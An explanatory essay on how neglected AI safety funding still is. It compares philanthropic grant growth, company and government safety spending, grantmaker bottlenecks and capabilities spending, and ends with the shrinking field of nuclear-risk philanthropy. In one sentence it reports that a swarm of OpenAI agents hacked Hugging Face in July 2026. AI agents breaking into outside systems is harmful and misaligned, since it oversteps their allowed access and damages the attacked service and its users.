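McAleese's fitted curve has the number of technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year, or 46 per cent over two years. Coefficient Giving's broader group of grants will have grown about sixfold over the two years to 2026. If staff numbers follow the curve, its grants will amount to around four times as much per researcher as in 2024. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to buy more computing power and to pay higher salaries so that they can compete for staff. Some of the extra money therefore pays for the same work at a higher price, and dollar totals exaggerate how far the field's real resources have grown.

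Including AI developers' spending raises the total, though by how much is hard to say. Their joint fund is small. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Its second group of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received just over $5 million. The companies' own safety teams cost far more. McAleese guesses that Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but accepts that he may have missed many people who work on safety part of the time. If, for illustration, each of those 85 people costs $2 million a year in pay and computing, the total is $170 million a year, which is more than Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025.

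A donor should count a company's own safety work if it replaces something the donor would otherwise fund. A company that is already fixing a fault in its own product doesn't need a grant to do it, but it can't supply independent scrutiny of itself. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that such a group would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

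Governments have started to pay for some independent testing. McAleese estimates that the UK's AI Security Institute has 75 staff, the European AI Office 50 and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10, together about 12 per cent of everyone he counts. Berger told Smith that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

### Total resources and yearly spending

If returns are logarithmic, tripling the total resources spent on a problem cuts the value of the next dollar to a third, unless the problem has become more important or more tractable. Tripling yearly spending has a smaller effect at first, because spending from earlier years still makes up much of the total.

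As an illustration, if philanthropists had spent $1 billion on AI safety by the end of 2024, the estimates for the 11 funders would bring the total to $1.55 billion at the end of 2025 and $3.35 billion at the end of 2026. Yearly spending more than triples from 2025 to 2026, but the total only slightly more than doubles, and the next dollar is worth 46 per cent as much at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. If spending then stayed at $1.8 billion a year, the total would reach three times its end-of-2025 level in about September 2027.

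This calculation assumes that old work is as useful as new work. That may be right for a mathematical result, but a test designed for the models of 2022 may be useless for those of 2026. If all safety work went out of date within a year, only the current year's spending would count, and the next dollar would keep 31 per cent of its value. The true figure is probably between 31 and 46 per cent, if the assumed $1 billion is about right.

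Yearly spending also matters more if people will solve the problem eventually and extra money only makes them solve it sooner. Another $10 million would bring the solution forward by about a week in a field that spends $0.55 billion a year, but by only about two days in one that spends $1.8 billion. The 80,000 Hours scale for comparing problems also uses yearly resources, and subtracts two points for each tenfold increase. On that scale, AI safety has lost about five points since 2015, so its importance and solvability combined would have to be about 300 times higher for the next dollar to do as much good as it did then.

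If the work has a deadline, such as the arrival of AI that could cause a catastrophe, a donor should look at the total that everyone will have spent by then, because future funding can lower the value of a donation made now. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2030. At $1.8 billion a year, the total would reach $10.6 billion. If spending rose to $5 billion a year from 2027, the total would reach $23.4 billion, and a dollar given today would do less than half as much good.

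AI safety may soon receive much more money. Berger told Smith that public share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to roughly $40 billion a year in new philanthropy across all causes. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field's yearly income would more than double. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and share prices could fall before they do.

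Coefficient Giving draws the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. It wants to give more now because organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than one that arrives in two years. The simple model treats early and late dollars alike. But if a grant in 2026 creates an organisation that can use $50 million well in 2028, it makes the later money more valuable.

The value of the next dollar may also have fallen less than these figures suggest because the cause now looks more important and more tractable. Coefficient Giving says many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. Its March letter adds that more capable models have made safety experiments more tractable, so technical research is now limited mainly by funding and talent rather than by a lack of useful lines of research. Suppose a funder's estimate of the chance that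 the danger arrives while its grants are still useful rises from 20 to 60 per cent. That would fully offset a tripling of resources. But if the danger arrives sooner, research also has less time to produce anything, so expecting it sooner doesn't always make a grant more valuable.

### Whether money is still scarce

Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI and now works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks AI safety has plenty of money but too few people to give it away. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that if he hires one fewer, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

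The post drew many objections. One commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, and asked why anyone would need more grantmakers to fund them. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want to rely less on Coefficient Giving. Its extra projects may do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or it may be waiting in a queue to be assessed.

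These reasons have different implications for a donor. If the extra projects fall below the standard, returns have already diminished and the field is less neglected than it was. If the organisation is waiting in a queue, another dollar could still do a lot of good, and a donor who knows the organisation well could give directly. An organisation that wants other sources of income also has a use for outside donors, however much Coefficient Giving has to spend.

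Another commenter compared an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety with about 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 per grantmaker, and thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more than that. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if they had funding. The same rough count of grantmakers also provides a check on Muehlhauser's claim. Fifty grantmakers who each direct $30 million a year would give away $1.5 billion, close to the $1.8 billion that the 11 funders expect to give in 2026. So the number of grantmakers could well be limiting the field's spending, although experienced ones may each handle much more.

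Staff shortages are uneven too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds strong programmes for training young technical researchers but a shortage of senior people to supervise them. This helps explain why job applicants complain of constant rejection while employers complain of a lack of talent. MATS, for example, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants to its training programme. More funding can't quickly produce researchers with ten years' experience, although higher pay can attract some from AI companies.

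Manifund, a platform that gives grant budgets to part-time grantmakers, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know projects the professional has never heard of. Its main example is $143,000 that it gave in 2023 to help start the research group Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution. Treating the grant like an investment in a company, Manifund estimates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its entire regranting budget to date. But the estimate is based on how much money a later funder provided, so it would rise if funders became richer, even if Timaeus did nothing to make AI safer. Manifund also made the argument while raising money for the programme.

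How much a dollar achieves depends on who holds it. Giving $10,000 to a large funder that already has more money than it can assess may add little this year. A donor who knows a capable researcher with no funding could do much more with the same sum. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, says there are still critical problems that "no one owns". Muehlhauser lists some of them, including better technology for checking compliance with AI agreements and a credible scorecard of AI companies. These problems may be badly neglected even though the field is well funded, but a donor should credit work on each one only with the risk it could reduce.

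### The comparison with spending on capabilities

People who think safety is still neglected often compare it with work on making AI more capable. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, compared with 21 per cent for technical safety staff. If the two groups kept growing at 35 and 21 per cent, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would triple in ten years.

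The gap between the resources for safety, *R*, and the resources for capabilities, *K*, doesn't show that another dollar for safety is especially valuable. Suppose the benefit is ln(*R*/*K*), a measure of how well safety keeps up. This equals ln(*R*) − ln(*K*), so its slope with respect to *R* is 1/*R*, which doesn't depend on *K*. If *K* rises tenfold and *R* stays the same, the world becomes more dangerous, but another dollar for safety does as much good as before.

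In a contest model, the chance of a good outcome is *R*/(*R* + *K*), where *R* is safety spending and *K* is capabilities spending. An extra safety dollar raises that chance by about *K*/(*R* + *K*)². While *R* is much smaller than *K*, this is close to 1/*K*, so a tenfold rise in capabilities spending cuts the value of the next safety dollar to about a tenth. In this model, the enormous difference between the two budgets is a reason for pessimism about donations, and perhaps for preferring measures that slow capabilities spending.

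Spending on capabilities can also affect the marginal value of safety funding by bringing the danger closer, making a catastrophe worse or giving safety researchers better models to study. It also makes researchers more expensive. Coefficient Giving notes that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. The ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending doesn't include these effects, so a donor has to estimate them separately.

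Comparisons with other large projects don't help much more. The same discussion included a comparison with work on climate change, which employs vastly more people. McAleese replied with estimates of about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, 400,000 people for the Apollo programme and one, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation. He used ChatGPT with web search to produce the figures for the large projects, but the range is wide enough to show that some problems need far more people than others, and nobody knows whether AI safety is one of them.

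A better argument that the world spends too little compares actual spending with an estimate of the best level. Unlike the ratio of safety to capabilities spending, this comparison concerns the value of extra spending. In about two thirds of Jones's simulations, the best level was at least 1 per cent of GDP, which for the United States is over 170 times what the 11 funders expect to give. But the comparison assumes that there is enough useful work to fund at that level, and the field already struggles to assess $1.8 billion of grants.

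### How Coefficient Giving now treats neglect

Coefficient Giving still prefers neglected causes, all else equal. But it says "a cause doesn't need to be neglected" for the organization to work on it, because donors who know a crowded field well can often find specific places where money still makes a large difference. By this standard, it could keep funding AI safety even if the field were no longer neglected.

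Coefficient Giving has also moved partly away from marginal reasoning. It used to concentrate on shifting money between its programmes until the last dollar in each did about the same amount of good. In his March 2026 letter, Berger writes that growing budgets call for more attention to ambitious goals and less to these trade-offs.

Berger's reason is that many of the best grants did far more good than the standard required, but staff had to find a founder, or in effect create the organisation, before there was anything to fund. Suppose a grantmaker can spend a month approving $10 million of ordinary renewals or six months starting an organisation that will do five times as much good with the same sum. If the renewals would go ahead with or without that grantmaker, the six months are better spent on the new organisation. A grantmaker who looked only at the next dollar would favour the renewals,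 because the new organisation does not exist yet.

Berger still accepts some marginal reasoning. Coefficient Giving says its causes still have far more good opportunities than money, and that funding anything above a fixed standard keeps it open to ideas from people who know a problem better than its staff do. Otherwise it could end up treating grantees as subcontractors for its own plan. Neglect also affects how much it gives. When Smith raised the criticism that philanthropists like Berger aren't investing in American democracy, Berger said Coefficient Giving does spend on it, but less than it might because the cause is "not as neglected".

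### Nuclear risk, a shrinking field

Philanthropic funding for work on nuclear weapons, by contrast, has shrunk. The MacArthur Foundation, for years the field's largest private funder, stopped making grants there after 2023. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports $460 million in grants over three decades, another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, and $30 million in closing grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says MacArthur recently provided roughly half of all philanthropic money in the field.

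It is uncertain how far the total has fallen. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, quotes yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map. They rise from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fall to $27.2 million in 2021. But the 2018 total is about 60% higher than an earlier figure for that year, $51.9 million, which Longview Philanthropy quotes from the Peace and Security Funding Index. Large multi-year grants may also make the yearly totals vary more than the amount of work does.

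If the value of the next dollar depends only on current spending, it tripled when spending fell from 2018 to 2021. If it depends on all past spending, it did not rise, because MacArthur's past spending still counts and other funders continue to add to the total. The truth is probably in between, since research from the 1990s remains available but experts who lose their jobs take their knowledge and contacts with them.

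Counting government spending changes the answer again. If governments spend $4 billion a year on reducing the same risk, losing $56.5 million of philanthropy would cut the total by only 1.4 per cent and barely change the value of the next dollar. But officials can't easily pay for independent criticism of their own policies, or hold unofficial talks with a rival when diplomacy has broken down, so the philanthropic total is the better measure for these activities. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for such talks, along with policy research and training for future officials.

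New donors have replaced some of the money. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that even with funders such as Longview, MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year. She thought filling that gap would not be enough, because the field was highly neglected even before MacArthur left. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) describes a group of foundations jointly distributing $10.2 million over two years. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone is nearly 16 times that amount.

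The consortium has more proposals than it can fund. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications, of which 12 received a total of $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy, the promising proposals asked for more than $68 million, over 12 times as much. AI safety was in a similar position in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute had $10 million to grant and received applications for nearly $100 million. Coefficient Giving now says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, while in the nuclear field many people with promising projects can't get funding. Longview entered 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, so its nuclear work seems to be short of grant money more than of staff to assess proposals.

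A donor guided by neglect alone would move some money from AI to nuclear risk, but MacArthur's reason for leaving complicates the case. Its goal was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stockpiles by 2025. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the foundation's board saw significant evidence that its grantees had made a difference, but "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. This is good evidence that philanthropy could not eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, but much weaker evidence that it cannot achieve smaller aims, such as a new crisis channel between two governments or a better estimate of China's nuclear programme. The consortium's first 12 grants included projects on both.
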